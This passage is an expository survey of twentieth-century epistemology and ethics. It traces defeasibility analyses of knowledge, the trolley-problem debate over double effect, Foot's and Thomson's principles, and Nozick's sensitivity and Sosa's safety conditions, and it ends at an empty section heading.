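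Klein's test has a similar problem, because one truth can undermine a belief in several ways. Suppose Linus is lying about owning the Lamborghini, but the cousin has just died and left it to him without his knowing. Dr Lamb truly believes that Linus owns the car, but most people would say she doesn't know it. The defeater, that Linus is lying, suggests that he doesn't own the car, which is false because he has inherited it. On this reading the defeater is misleading, and Dr Lamb knows after all.

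De Almeida and Fett answer that Linus's dishonesty destroys her justification directly, whatever else it suggests. That is the more natural reading. But if a defeater is genuine whenever at least one route avoids falsehood, Mrs Grabit's statement may be a genuine defeater too. A person who ought to know did say that Tom has a twin, and arguably that fact alone casts doubt on an identification by sight.

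Levy (1978) objected to Klein's distinction in *Misleading defeaters*, and Klein (1979) replied in *Misleading "misleading defeaters"*. Work on the details continued for decades. In 2016 de Almeida and Fett filled what they considered a gap in Klein's account by proving that, when a defeater is misleading, the proposition that ultimately defeats the justification is always false.

### News that everyone else has heard

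Gilbert Harman described a misleading defeater that does seem to take away knowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a reporter sees the assassination of a political leader and dictates the story to a news agency. Jill reads it in the paper and believes it. By then the leader's supporters have falsely announced on nationwide television that the bullet killed someone else in the entourage, but Jill missed the broadcast. Harman concludes that she does not know that the leader is dead, although her source is excellent and her belief is true.

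The broadcast would undermine Jill's belief by falsely suggesting that the leader survived. It looks misleading in the same way as Mrs Grabit's statement, so Klein's distinction seems to imply that Jill knows. Klein was unsure of the verdict. He asked what we should say if the newspapers had picked up Mrs Grabit's story, and whether the number of false reports would make a difference. He allowed that when enough normally reliable sources deny something, their denial might itself be a genuine defeater.

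De Almeida and Fett regard this flexibility as a strength, because people's verdicts on such cases vary. They say the same about Klein's case of Loretta, who has correctly worked out that she owes $500 in tax. Her accountant has checked her return and found no errors, but his unopened letter to her mistakenly reads "your return contains errors". Some people will treat the letter as a genuine defeater and others as a misleading one. A good theory should leave unclear cases unclear, but these cases can't test the theory if each reader can sort the defeaters to suit their own verdict.

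Other philosophers have tried to specify which misleading evidence matters. John Pollock and Richard Swinburne proposed, roughly, that evidence a person lacks can destroy their knowledge if it is widely known in their society. This proposal agrees with Harman's verdict on Jill. It also implies that you would no longer know who stole the library book if Mrs Grabit told her story on television, however deluded she was.

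Another proposal is that the evidence must be easy to get. It fits a different case of Harman's, in which your friend Donald has gone to Italy for the summer. As a joke, he arranges for a friend in San Francisco to post you letters saying that he is in San Francisco. If two of them are lying unopened in your house, perhaps you don't know that Donald is in Italy. It is less clear whether you know this if the letters are still at the local post office, or on a plane from California.

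These proposals add an exception to an exception. Every undermining truth defeats knowledge unless it is misleading, but a misleading truth still defeats knowledge if it is well known or close at hand. A theorist could avoid listing exceptions by excluding whatever evidence destroys knowledge, and Harman once did so. According to Levy, Harman required in a 1970 paper that there be no "special" counter-evidence, meaning evidence that undermines a claim to know. Harman admitted in a footnote that the word "is and is meant to be a fudge". The requirement would make a definition of knowledge circular.

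Someone could apply Lehrer and Paxson's definition without any view about who knows what, so it is not circular, but it misclassifies some cases. Klein's distinction doesn't mention knowledge either, and it handles more cases. In difficult cases, though, it is hard to see how anyone would choose between the possible routes to defeat without first deciding whether the person knows.

### Belief that survives every truth

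If all defeaters count, there is no need to sort them. Jaakko Hintikka had remarked in 1962 that someone who claims to know something implicitly denies that any further information would have changed their mind. Klein and Risto Hilpinen both held in 1971, according to Barker, that a person who knows something could learn any other truth, in any way, without losing the original justification. Hans Rott and Robert Stalnaker later studied a formal version that concerns belief instead of justification, in which S knows *p* if and only if *p* is true, S believes *p*, and S would still believe *p* after learning any truth.

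The usual model ranks possible situations by how plausible S finds them. S believes whatever holds in all the most plausible situations. When S learns something, S discards the situations that the new information rules out and believes whatever holds in all the most plausible ones left. In this model, a belief in *p* would survive S learning any truth exactly when *p* holds in every situation that S finds at least as plausible as the actual one.

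To see why, call the actual situation *w*. If *p* fails in some situation *v* that is at least as plausible as *w*, S could learn the truth that the situation is either *v* or *w*. Then *v* would be among the most plausible situations left, and S would stop believing *p*. Now suppose instead that *p* holds in every situation at least as plausible as *w*. No truth can rule out *w*, so whatever S learns, the most plausible situations left are at least as plausible as *w*. Since *p* holds in all of them, S still believes *p*.

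The analysis gives the correct result for the office with Nogot and Haveit. Smith finds it most plausible that Nogot owns a Ford, less plausible that nobody in the office does, and least plausible that only Haveit does, which is the actual situation. "Someone in the office owns a Ford" is false in the second situation, where nobody owns one, so on this analysis Smith does not know it.

In the Grabit case, you find it most plausible that Tom stole the book and his mother said nothing. If you would believe her on hearing her story, then you find it more plausible that a twin stole the book and she is telling the truth than that Tom stole it and she is deluded. But Tom did steal it, and she is deluded. "Tom stole the book" is therefore false in a situation you find more plausible than the actual one, so on this version you do not know that he did. The version is precise and not circular, but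 it fails on the counterexample that Lehrer and Paxson published in 1969.

### Counterexamples since 2010

Later critics have claimed that the approach is too weak even with Klein's distinction. In *Os anulabilismos de Klein e de Swain e o problema de Gettier*, Valcarenghi (2010) offers two Gettier-type cases that he says contain no genuine defeater, so Klein's theory and a related one by Marshall Swain would count both cases as knowledge. He argues that the same problem affects every defeasibility theory.

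Williams raises a different objection, that if you know something from experience, the theory prevents you from knowing that you know it. He makes this argument in *Not Knowing that you Know* and defends it against Rodrigo Borges in *Still a New Problem for Defeasibility* (2016). To know that you know, you would apparently have to know that there was no genuine defeater among the truths you had never encountered. Barker had thought this an advantage of the theory. On his view, ordinary knowledge requires our background assumptions to be harmless, but doesn't require us to be able to defend them. So a sceptic who shows that we can't justify them has shown only that we may not know that we know.

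By this time philosophers had largely lost interest in the approach. De Almeida and Fett write that it dominated the theory of knowledge in the 1970s, but when they checked the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the analysis of knowledge in December 2014, it contained neither the word "defeasibility" nor Klein's name. They examined three objections to the approach and found no good philosophical reason for this neglect. If they are right, new counterexamples became less frequent at least partly because fewer people were looking for them.

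Attempts to amend the definition of knowledge continued. In *When does falsehood preclude knowledge?*, Feit and Cullison (2011) tried to state exactly when a falsehood prevents someone from knowing a truth. They argued that only some false grounds prevent knowledge, and that a falsehood can prevent it without being a ground for the belief. They started with a theory called "No Essential Falsehood-Justifying Grounds" and ended with one called "Doesn't Justify the Denial of a Defeater".

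The second name suggests a revision of Lehrer and Paxson's idea, in which the test is whether the person's justification for *p* also justifies denying some defeater. On this reading, the revision would deal with the case of the family's lawyer, because what you saw in the library gives you no reason to deny that Mrs Grabit made a statement, even if the lawyer's remark does. Smith's evidence about Nogot, however, is a reason to deny that Nogot owns no Ford.

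Eleven years later, Kirschenheiter's *Objecting to the 'Doesn't Justify the Denial of a Defeater' Theory of Knowledge* (2022) presented new counterexamples to both theories. Feit and Cullison do not appear to have answered them in print.

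## Double effect and the trolley cases, 1967 to 1985

While some philosophers were amending the definition of knowledge, others began to test principles about killing in the same way. They started with the centuries-old principle of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

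Histories of the principle usually begin with what Thomas Aquinas wrote about self-defence in the thirteenth century. Sharifzadeh, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics*, quotes his view that a private person may not intend to kill an attacker, though a soldier fighting an enemy may. Later Catholic moralists developed a test for any act that has both a good and a bad effect. In its classical form, such an act is permissible if

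1. the act is good or neutral in itself,
2. the person intends only the good effect,
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The version in Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) also requires that there be no better way to achieve the good.

The fourth condition matters because the principle would otherwise excuse almost any harm that a person foresaw but did not intend. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) gives the example of merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil. They want only the money, but earning a living does not justify killing customers, so double effect still forbids the sale.

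### The tram driver, the judge and the cave

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, was writing about abortion. Catholics who relied on double effect held that a surgeon could perform a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman, because the death of the fetus was only a side effect. They also held that a surgeon could not crush a child's skull during labour, even if the mother would otherwise die. Many non-Catholics thought this was sophistry. But opponents of double effect often seemed able to judge actions only by the size of the harm, and Foot wanted to know whether they could reject the principle without being limited to that test.

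Her best-known case is the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he punishes someone for a certain crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it, but he could frame an innocent man and have him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled by the idea of framing someone.

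Double effect explains the difference. If the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump off and hit him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim to die, so if the hanging failed he would have to find another way to kill him. Foot noticed that this also makes death more certain in the judge's case, which could distort the comparison, so she asked readers to treat the deaths as certain in both cases.

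Foot's second pair of cases came from medicine. One patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug, and five others need a fifth of it each. Foot thought that doctors should save the five, but that they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if it would save several people. In a short reply printed after the essay, Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed about the drug. She argued that a doctor who gave it all to the one patient would wrong nobody, because the five had no claim on it except that it should not go to waste. But she agreed that the doctor may save the five, so her objection doesn't undermine the contrast with the serum case.

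In the third story, a large man is leading a party out of a cave when he gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Foot first used the story to argue that the cavers can't claim they intended only to blow the man into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But supporters of double effect have found it hard to specify how close an effect must be to a person's aim to count as intended.

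Foot then used the cave case against double effect itself. In one version the man's head is inside the cave, so he will drown with everyone else if they do nothing. Foot thought it reasonable to use the dynamite, since he will die either way. A rule against ever intending an innocent person's death forbids this, so the rule is too strong.

### Harm and aid

Foot's main counterexample showed that double effect is also too weak. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be no use to anyone, so it is a side effect, and saving five lives is as good a reason for causing it as it was in the tram driver's case. Double effect therefore permits making the gas. Foot judged that making it would be wrong, and added that the dead patient's relatives would presumably win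 if they sued the hospital.

A supporter could reply that double effect is only one principle among several, and that another principle forbids making the gas. Foot leaves room for this reply, because she defines double effect as the principle that people may *sometimes* cause as a side effect what they may not intend. But if another principle explains why the hospital may not make the gas, it might also explain why the judge may not frame an innocent man, which would reduce the need for double effect.

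Foot proposed that people have negative duties, such as not to kill or rob, and positive duties to give aid, and that the negative ones are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury. The judge's case is different because he would have to injure one man to aid five. Doctors allocating the scarce drug are only choosing whom to aid, whereas making the serum or the gas would require injuring someone. The principle also explains why we may refuse to torture one person even if a tyrant threatens to torture five unless we do.

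Foot's principle did not fit so well the case of someone who decides not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need his body. This is a failure to aid, but it seems much worse than an ordinary one. Double effect explains why, since the person is aiming at the beggar's death. Foot suggested that people presumably see it as a breach of a negative duty, but that stretches negative duty to cover letting someone die. She did not claim that her principle was the only one, or that it is always wrong to injure one person for the sake of others.

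### The bystander at the switch

In 1976 Judith Thomson changed the trolley case so that the driver shouts that the brakes have failed and then dies of shock, leaving a passenger named Frank to decide whether to turn the trolley. According to *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of course notes, she concluded that Foot's principle would forbid Frank to turn it, just as it forbids a surgeon to cut up a healthy man for his organs.

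Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the passenger with someone out for a walk beside the track, in the case now usually called Switch. The driver has fainted and the trolley is heading for five workmen, but the bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A driver who did nothing would kill the five by driving into them, but a bystander who did nothing would only fail to save them. Throwing the switch therefore means killing one person to aid five others, which Foot's principle forbids. Thomson judged that the bystander may do it, so the principle is too strong. Double effect had given the accepted verdict, that throwing the switch is permissible, because the one workman's death is a side effect.

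Thomson had less support for this verdict than for the others. She reported that everyone she had asked agreed about the driver and the surgeon, but for the bystander she relied on "my own feeling". The principle she was attacking, that killing one is worse than letting five die, was also simpler than Foot's. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* recounts that she later decided she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution.

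Her other objection concerned the surgeon's case, Transplant. Five of his patients will die without transplants. A healthy young man who has come in for a check-up could supply all the organs they need, but he refuses to donate. Thomson added that the five are dying because the surgeon poisoned them to inherit their money, and that he has since repented. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, and if he takes the young man's organs, he will have killed only one. Under the rule of doing the least injury, it seems that he should operate, but Thomson thought it plain that he must not.

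Thomson considered an amendment on Foot's behalf, which limited the rule to a choice between doing something "here and now" that kills five and doing something here and now that kills one. The amended rule does not apply to the surgeon, because he gave the poison months ago. She asked why the present tense should matter, and suggested that a person deciding what to do can choose only among the options open now. But the amendment does not help with Switch, because the bystander who stands still does nothing to the five.

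### Doing something to the threat

Thomson's 1976 paper also introduced the case now called Footbridge. A man on a bridge over the track sees a runaway trolley heading for five people, and he can stop it only by pushing a very heavy man into its path. Most people judge that he may not push the man.

To explain these verdicts, Thomson proposed that what matters when someone redistributes a threat is whether they act on the threat or on a person. The bystander turns a trolley, whereas the man on the bridge pushes someone. The course notes *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022) describe another pair of cases, in which a Russian nuclear bomb is heading for New York. One president can deflect it onto the smaller city of Worcester. Another can stop it only by launching an American bomb at Worcester. Most people think the first may act and the second may not.

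| | Switch | Footbridge | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual verdict | May turn the trolley | May not push | May not operate |
| Cause the fewest deaths | May | May | May |
| Double effect | May | May not | May not |
| Foot's principle | May not | May not | May not |
| Thomson's 1976 principle | May | May not | May not |

Double effect and Thomson's 1976 principle both match all three verdicts, so these cases cannot decide between them. In the hospital gas case, double effect permits making the gas, but Thomson's principle forbids it, because making the gas does nothing to the illnesses that threaten the five and poisons someone who was in no danger.

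It is hard to say what counts as doing something to a person, since a bystander who sends a trolley into a workman seems to do something to him. The natural reading of the principle is that an agent may divert an existing threat but not create a new one. Barnwell (2010), in *Trolley Cases and Being "in the Realm"*, tests this reading with a case from the philosopher Peter Unger. Abigail can save five people from an empty trolley by making another empty trolley collide with it. Both will derail, run down a hill and kill a man asleep in a hammock in his yard. She acts only on trolleys, as Frank does, yet Unger reported that most people thought she acted wrongly. If they are right, the principle is too weak, although someone could object that the second trolley is a new threat.

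Barnwell adds a case in which a crane operator lowers a section of bridge onto the track to derail the trolley, and the trolley kills a workman standing on that section. This counterexample is less convincing because the operator moves the workman into the trolley's path and so arguably does something to him.

By 1985 Thomson was no longer satisfied with her earlier paper either, and remarked that she seemed to have been "blundering around in the dark" when she wrote it.

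### The loop

Thomson began again with Kant's idea that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means. To make this precise, she proposed that an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon could not save his five patients without the young man, so he uses the young man. The bystander at the switch could still save the five if the workman on the side track vanished, so the bystander does not use the workman.

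The Loop case adds track to Switch. Beyond the fork, the two tracks curve round and join, so a trolley sent down either one would reach the people on the other unless something stopped it. The five are thin, but together their bodies would stop the trolley before it reached the one, who is heavy enough to stop it before it reached the five. Thomson judged that the bystander may still turn the trolley, because a piece of track that the trolley never reaches can't make a major moral difference. But if the heavy man vanished, the trolley would run round the loop and kill the five from the other side. By her test, the bystander therefore uses him as the surgeon uses the young man, so a ban on using people is too strong.

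Liao presents Loop as Thomson's challenge to double effect, and philosophers have often used it that way. Thomson's 1985 paper states its target as the idea of using one person to save five, and mentions double effect only in footnotes. But the argument also applies easily to double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means. The five survive only if the trolley hits the man, so hitting him looks like the bystander's means of saving them.

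One reply is that the bystander does not intend the man's death, since the plan requires his body to stop the trolley but would work just as well if he survived. But the same is true of someone who pushes the heavy man off the footbridge. Lecture notes that share Thomson's title, *The Trolley Problem*, point out that the pusher wants only the heavy man's bulk and would be delighted if the man walked away unharmed. If the reply works, double effect no longer forbids pushing, and it loses one of the verdicts that made it attractive. Frances Kamm later offered a narrower reply, that the bystander turns the trolley *because* it will hit the man but not *in order to* hit him.

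A defender of double effect could instead reject the verdict. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uncomfortable about turning the trolley in Loop than in Switch. Her version may also make turning the trolley seem more acceptable than it should, because the one man is already in danger. If the five were not there, the trolley would go round and kill him. Liao suggests stipulating that in that case it would roll on harmlessly.

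### Thomson's principle of 1985

Thomson's new principle had two clauses. An agent may kill one person to save five only if

1. the agent saves the five by making what already threatens them threaten the one instead, and
2. the means of doing this do not themselves infringe a stringent right of the one.

Transplant fails the first clause, because organ failure threatens the five and a scalpel threatens the young man. The hospital gas case fails it too. In case the patients' illnesses were affecting the verdict, Thomson changed the story so that a ceiling was about to fall on the five, and holding it up would release the fumes. She still thought it wrong to hold up the ceiling. But if fumes were already drifting from the building next door towards a room with five people, she thought it permissible to deflect them towards a room with one.

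The footbridge case meets the first clause, since the trolley would hit the heavy man instead of the five. It fails the second, because pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. If the bystander at the switch turned the trolley towards the workman and it somehow missed him, the bystander would not have wronged him.

Thomson had to amend the second clause within the paper. In one case, the heavy man is leaning on a handrail, and wobbling it will tip him over. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, so the clause as first stated would permit it. She therefore counted as means everything the agent must succeed in doing for the trolley to threaten the one instead of the five, including toppling the man off the bridge. In another case, the bystander at the switch has to cross the workman's land without permission, or borrow his nail file. These acts infringe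 the workman's rights, but people told her they were clearly permissible, so she narrowed the clause to rule out only means that infringe a stringent right.

The first of these amendments, which Thomson made to deal with the handrail, may forbid turning the trolley in Loop, which she permits. Turning the trolley there does not by itself end the threat to the five, because the trolley would come round and hit them from behind if it did not run into the heavy man first. By the stricter definition, running it into him therefore seems to be part of the means, and doing that surely infringes a stringent right.

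People can also disagree about how "stringent" a right is. In one case, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on an unused side track and promised that no trolley will ever run there. A trolley is now heading for five workmen on the main track, and the mayor can turn it onto the side track, where one patient is having lunch. Thomson thought he plainly may not turn it, and was greatly surprised that some people thought he may. She concluded that they must consider the patient's right less stringent than she did. But if people decide how stringent a right is by asking whether the mayor may act, they cannot use the principle to settle that question.

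Thomson was more careful about circularity elsewhere. She rejected the simpler claim that the bystander infringes no right of the workman's, because she saw that the only apparent reason to believe it was that turning the trolley is permissible, which was what she had to explain. She preferred to accept that he does infringe the workman's right to life, but permissibly. She also admitted that it was not clear to her why diverting an existing threat should be the one exception to the ban on killing. This exception has less independent support than the distinction she drew in the violinist case, and rests mainly on its fit with the verdicts.

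The seminar handout *The Trolley Problem* (2007) sets Kamm's Lazy Susan case against Thomson's principle. The case suggests that the principle's first clause is too strong. The five are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will ram into a bystander and kill him. Pushing it seems permissible, but Thomson's principle forbids it because the turntable, not the trolley, kills the bystander, and the turntable threatened no one before the push.

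The last column of the table below gives an earlier principle that already yielded the accepted verdict on the counterexample to the later one.

| Principle | Case that prompted it | Case that broke it | Direction | Earlier principle that handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Killing in self-defence | The hospital gas | Too weak | None of these |
| Double effect | The same | The trapped man who will drown anyway | Too strong | Cause the fewest deaths |
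| Foot's principle | The hospital gas | Switch | Too strong | Double effect |
| Foot's principle | The same | The surgeon who poisoned his patients | Too weak | Double effect |
| Thomson's 1976 principle | Frank on the trolley | The man in the hammock | Too weak | Foot's principle |
| No using one person to save five | Transplant compared with Switch | Loop | Too strong | Thomson's 1976 principle |
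| Thomson's 1985 principle | Loop and the hospital gas | The Lazy Susan | Too strong | Double effect |

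## Sensitivity and safety, from 1981

Goldman's 1976 proposal left open which possibilities a person must be able to rule out to know something. Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement of part of his 1981 book, used close possible cases to deal with this. A possible case is a way things could have gone, and it is close if little would have had to be different for it to happen. A case in which you missed the bus this morning is probably close, while one in which nobody ever invented buses is not.

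### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick kept the conditions that p is true and that S believes p. He dropped justification and added two others:

3. If p were false, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Philosophers now call condition 3 sensitivity. S's belief that p is sensitive if S would not believe p in the closest cases where p is false, even if S would be fooled in some more remote case.

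Nozick meant condition 4 to require that S also believe p in the other close cases in which p is true, so it adds to the conditions that p is true and that S believes it. His example is a man floating in a tank, whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not have it if he were anywhere else. But the operators could just as well have given him a different belief, so there are close cases in which he is in the tank and doesn't believe it. The man therefore fails condition 4 and does not know that he is in the tank.

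The two conditions give the accepted verdict in several cases that were counterexamples to earlier analyses. If nobody in Smith's office owned a Ford, Smith would still believe that somebody did, because Nogot would still be pretending to own one. This holds whether Smith reasons from a false premise or from Feldman's true one. In the county of fake barns, if the thing in front of Henry were not a barn, it might well be a facade, and he would still take it for a barn. Condition 4 covers the case of Jill, who missed the broadcast falsely denying that the leader was dead. In close possible situations she sees the broadcast and stops believing the truth, so she does not know it.

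### The grandmother and the method clause

Nozick found a counterexample to his own conditions, which *Nozick's defense of closure* quotes. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he were ill or dead, her relatives would tell her that he was well, to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. Her belief is therefore not sensitive, yet she plainly knows that he is well. The conditions were too strong, and Nozick amended them to mention the method M by which S forms the belief:

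3. If p were false and S used M to decide whether p, S would not believe p by M.
4. If p were true and S used M to decide whether p, S would believe p by M.

The grandmother's method was to look at her grandson. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that something was wrong. What her relatives would have told her no longer counts.

The amendment requires some way of telling methods apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick held that a person must be able to notice any difference between two methods. That is enough for the grandmother, who can tell seeing from hearing. The implication for Jill, who read the newspaper, is less clear. If reading the paper and then watching the broadcast is the same method, she still fails condition 4. If it is a different method, the close cases in which she watches the broadcast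 no longer count, and she knows that the leader is dead after all. The amendment may therefore have undone Nozick's earlier success with Jill's case.

### Red barns and distant tanks

In Saul Kripke's version of the barn case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the facades in Henry's county are always green and real barns are always red, but Henry does not know that colour matters. He looks at a real barn and believes that there is a red barn in front of him. This belief is sensitive, because if there were no red barn there, he would see at most a green facade and would not believe that he saw a red barn. His belief that there is a barn in front of him is not sensitive, because a green facade would have fooled him. On Nozick's theory, Henry therefore knows that there is a red barn but does not know that there is a barn.

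This result is strange whatever one thinks of the original fake barn case. People who think Henry knows he sees a barn will reject it, and those who think he doesn't will usually say he doesn't know he sees a red barn either, which makes sensitivity too weak as well.

The case breaks a principle called closure, which says that if S knows p, and knows that p entails q, then S knows q, or at least comes to know it by deducing it. Nozick had already rejected closure deliberately. In his example, p is that he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, and q is that he is not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulates his brain to make him believe p. Clearly, p entails q. If p were false, he would be standing up, lying down or in a neighbouring town, and would not believe that he was on the chair. But if q were false, he would be in the tank, still believing q. So on his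 account he knows p but does not know q.

Nozick thought this was a virtue. He argued that sceptics are right that we can't know we are not in such a tank, but wrong to conclude that we don't know where we are sitting. Most philosophers of knowledge have found this unacceptable, because it would commit them to statements such as "George knows that he has hands, but he doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon", which Keith DeRose called "abominable conjunctions". Nozick could accept this result about tanks because the sceptic's argument has always been puzzling, but nobody was puzzled about whether a red barn is a barn.

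### The rubbish chute

In 1999 Ernest Sosa, who had been among the first to propose the no-defeater condition, gave a simpler reason to reject sensitivity. In his example, he drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his high-rise building and knows that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag were not going to arrive, it would presumably be because it would snag on the way down, which hardly ever happens. But a later snag could not affect what he believed when he let go, so he would still have believed that the bag would arrive.

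The method clause does not help, because Sosa would use the same method in both cases. Sensitivity is therefore too strong a condition for knowledge, and it also wrongly rules out most of what people know about the future. The old analysis did not have this fault, since it correctly counted Sosa's justified true belief about the bag as knowledge.

### Reversing the conditional

Sosa proposed to turn Nozick's condition round. He called the new condition safety.

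| | Sensitivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | If p were false, S would not believe p | If S were to believe p, p would be true |
| Cases that matter | The closest cases in which p is false, however remote | The close cases in which S believes p |
| The bag will reach the basement | Not met | Met, if a snag is not a close case |
| I am not in a tank on Alpha Centauri | Not met | Met, if no such tank is close |

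The two conditions differ because statements about what would have happened do not follow the usual rule that "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Olga went to a party and Boris did not, although he would have gone if she had stayed away. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone.

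A belief can also be sensitive but not safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case of Goldman's in which Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the closest case in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. In other close cases she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her actual belief is not safe, and safety gives the better verdict by denying that she knows her temperature.

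### Three versions of safety

On the standard account of these conditionals, the actual case is the closest case to itself. "If S were to believe p, p would be true" would then hold whenever S's belief that p was true, and even William's lucky guess about the coin would be safe. Sosa rejected that account and took the conditional to mean that p is true in all the close cases in which S believes it.

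In Timothy Williamson's version, from 2000, a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He allows no false beliefs in any case that is similar enough. Someone who looks at a tree and correctly judges it to be 412 inches tall does not know this, because they could easily have made the same judgement if the tree had been an inch taller. Williamson did not intend safety as part of an analysis of knowledge. He thinks we can't fully explain which cases are similar enough without using the idea of knowledge.

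Duncan Pritchard derived his version from an account of luck in which an event is lucky if it happens but fails to happen in many close cases. People are lucky if a sniper's bullet misses them by a metre, and luckier if it misses by a centimetre. In 2005 Pritchard required a belief to be true in nearly all, if not all, close cases in which the person forms it in the same way. He later required it to be true in most close cases and all very close ones.

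Whether a belief is safe depends on how much error a version of the safety condition allows. Most people say that Sosa knows the trash bag he drops down a chute will reach the basement, but that the holder of one ticket in a large lottery does not know it will lose, even after the draw, if she has not heard the result. Yet the bag may be more likely to snag than the ticket is to win. The belief about the bag is unsafe if every unlikely failure counts as a close case, and the belief about the ticket is safe if none does.

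Williamson answers that closeness is not a matter of probability. If you are safe from being shot by each person in the world, you are safe from being shot. But many small risks can add up to a large one, so being safe can't just mean being at small risk. A defender might add that a lottery win requires only a few numbered balls to fall differently, but perhaps a snag requires only that the bag fall with a fold of plastic on the other side.

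### Truths that could not have been false

Suppose a student tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin selects the first, which is true, but the student doesn't know that it is true. The belief still meets the safety condition, because 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible case, so there is no close case in which the student believes it falsely. *Global safety* explains that beliefs in necessary truths meet this condition trivially. Sensitivity had a related problem, which Nozick acknowledged, because there is no case in which a necessary truth is false.

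Pritchard's amendment requires that S could not easily have used the same method to form a false belief in a *different* proposition. The student could easily have believed the falsehood about 32 ÷ 0.67, so the amended condition correctly rules out knowledge. It also helps with Henry if he thinks "that is a barn" about the building in front of him. That building could not easily have been anything but a barn, but he could easily have thought "that is a barn" about a facade.

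The amendment can exclude too much, however. In *Saving safety from counterexamples*, Grundmann (2020) describes someone who sees a real cup on a table where somebody might easily have left a fake spoon. Looking could easily have produced a false belief about a spoon, so if any false belief from the same method counts, this person does not know that there is a cup. Williamson's later versions include similar propositions and similar methods, but counting only false beliefs about similar propositions may not solve this, because a cup is in some respects more like a spoon than 42 × 17 = 714 is like 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40.

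### Dangers that did not materialise

From 2004, critics argued that people can have knowledge without safety. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh described a man who pours a glass of water and correctly believes it is pure. The woman next to him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass, and he would still have believed the water was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh judge that he knows the water is pure.

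*Unsafe Knowledge* (Comesaña 2005) gives the best-known case of a belief that seems to be knowledge but isn't safe. Andy is giving a Halloween party and has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell people that the party is down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael there, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. A guest who knows nothing of this plan seriously considers coming disguised as Michael, but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him to go left, and the party is there. He seems to know where the party is, but he could easily have worn the disguise, heard the same directions and been wrong.

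In a 2009 case from Christoph Kelp, an enemy of Bertrand Russell wants him to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the grandfather clock. The enemy will interfere only if Russell comes down at some other time. Russell happens to come down at 8:22 and learns the time from a clock that is working properly. Kelp judges that Russell knows the time, though he could easily have stayed in bed another minute and been deceived.

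In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus (2012) replied that none of these people was in danger of error when he formed his belief. Bogardus compared them to someone who finds a gas mask just as poisonous gas begins to fill the room. This person was in danger a moment ago but can now breathe safely. Likewise, once the guest has decided not to dress as Michael, Judy's directions cannot easily mislead him.

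That reply treats the guest's decision as settled when we look for close cases. If we do the same elsewhere, safety no longer gives some of the verdicts that made it attractive. Suppose Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom, where the owner might easily have put out white shoes that would have looked the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that she does not know the shoes are red. But the owner had chosen the red ones before she walked in, so by Bogardus's reasoning the danger had passed for her too. Grundmann objects on similar grounds that we need a good reason for choosing which parts of the situation to hold fixed.

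Others amended the condition. In 2002 Sosa had allowed that people can know something from a sign that is reliable only under a certain condition, as long as that condition guides them in accepting the sign. This does not seem to help the guest, who would have believed Judy whatever he looked like. In *Safety*, McBride adds that the condition need not guide the person if it holds in all close cases. He thinks the guest meets this requirement, because the guest's decision not to dress as Michael keeps him out of the disguise in all close cases. If the guest had decided by tossing a coin, the condition would not hold in all close cases, and McBride is inclined to say that the guest would not know.

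McBride admits that further details might show the original decision to be less secure, and suggests that people would then be less willing to say that the guest knew. The amended condition can therefore fit either verdict on the party. Williams (2018), in *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving*, argues that the case never refuted Sosa's 2002 condition, and that neither that condition nor McBride's is enough to turn a true belief into knowledge.

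### The atomic clock

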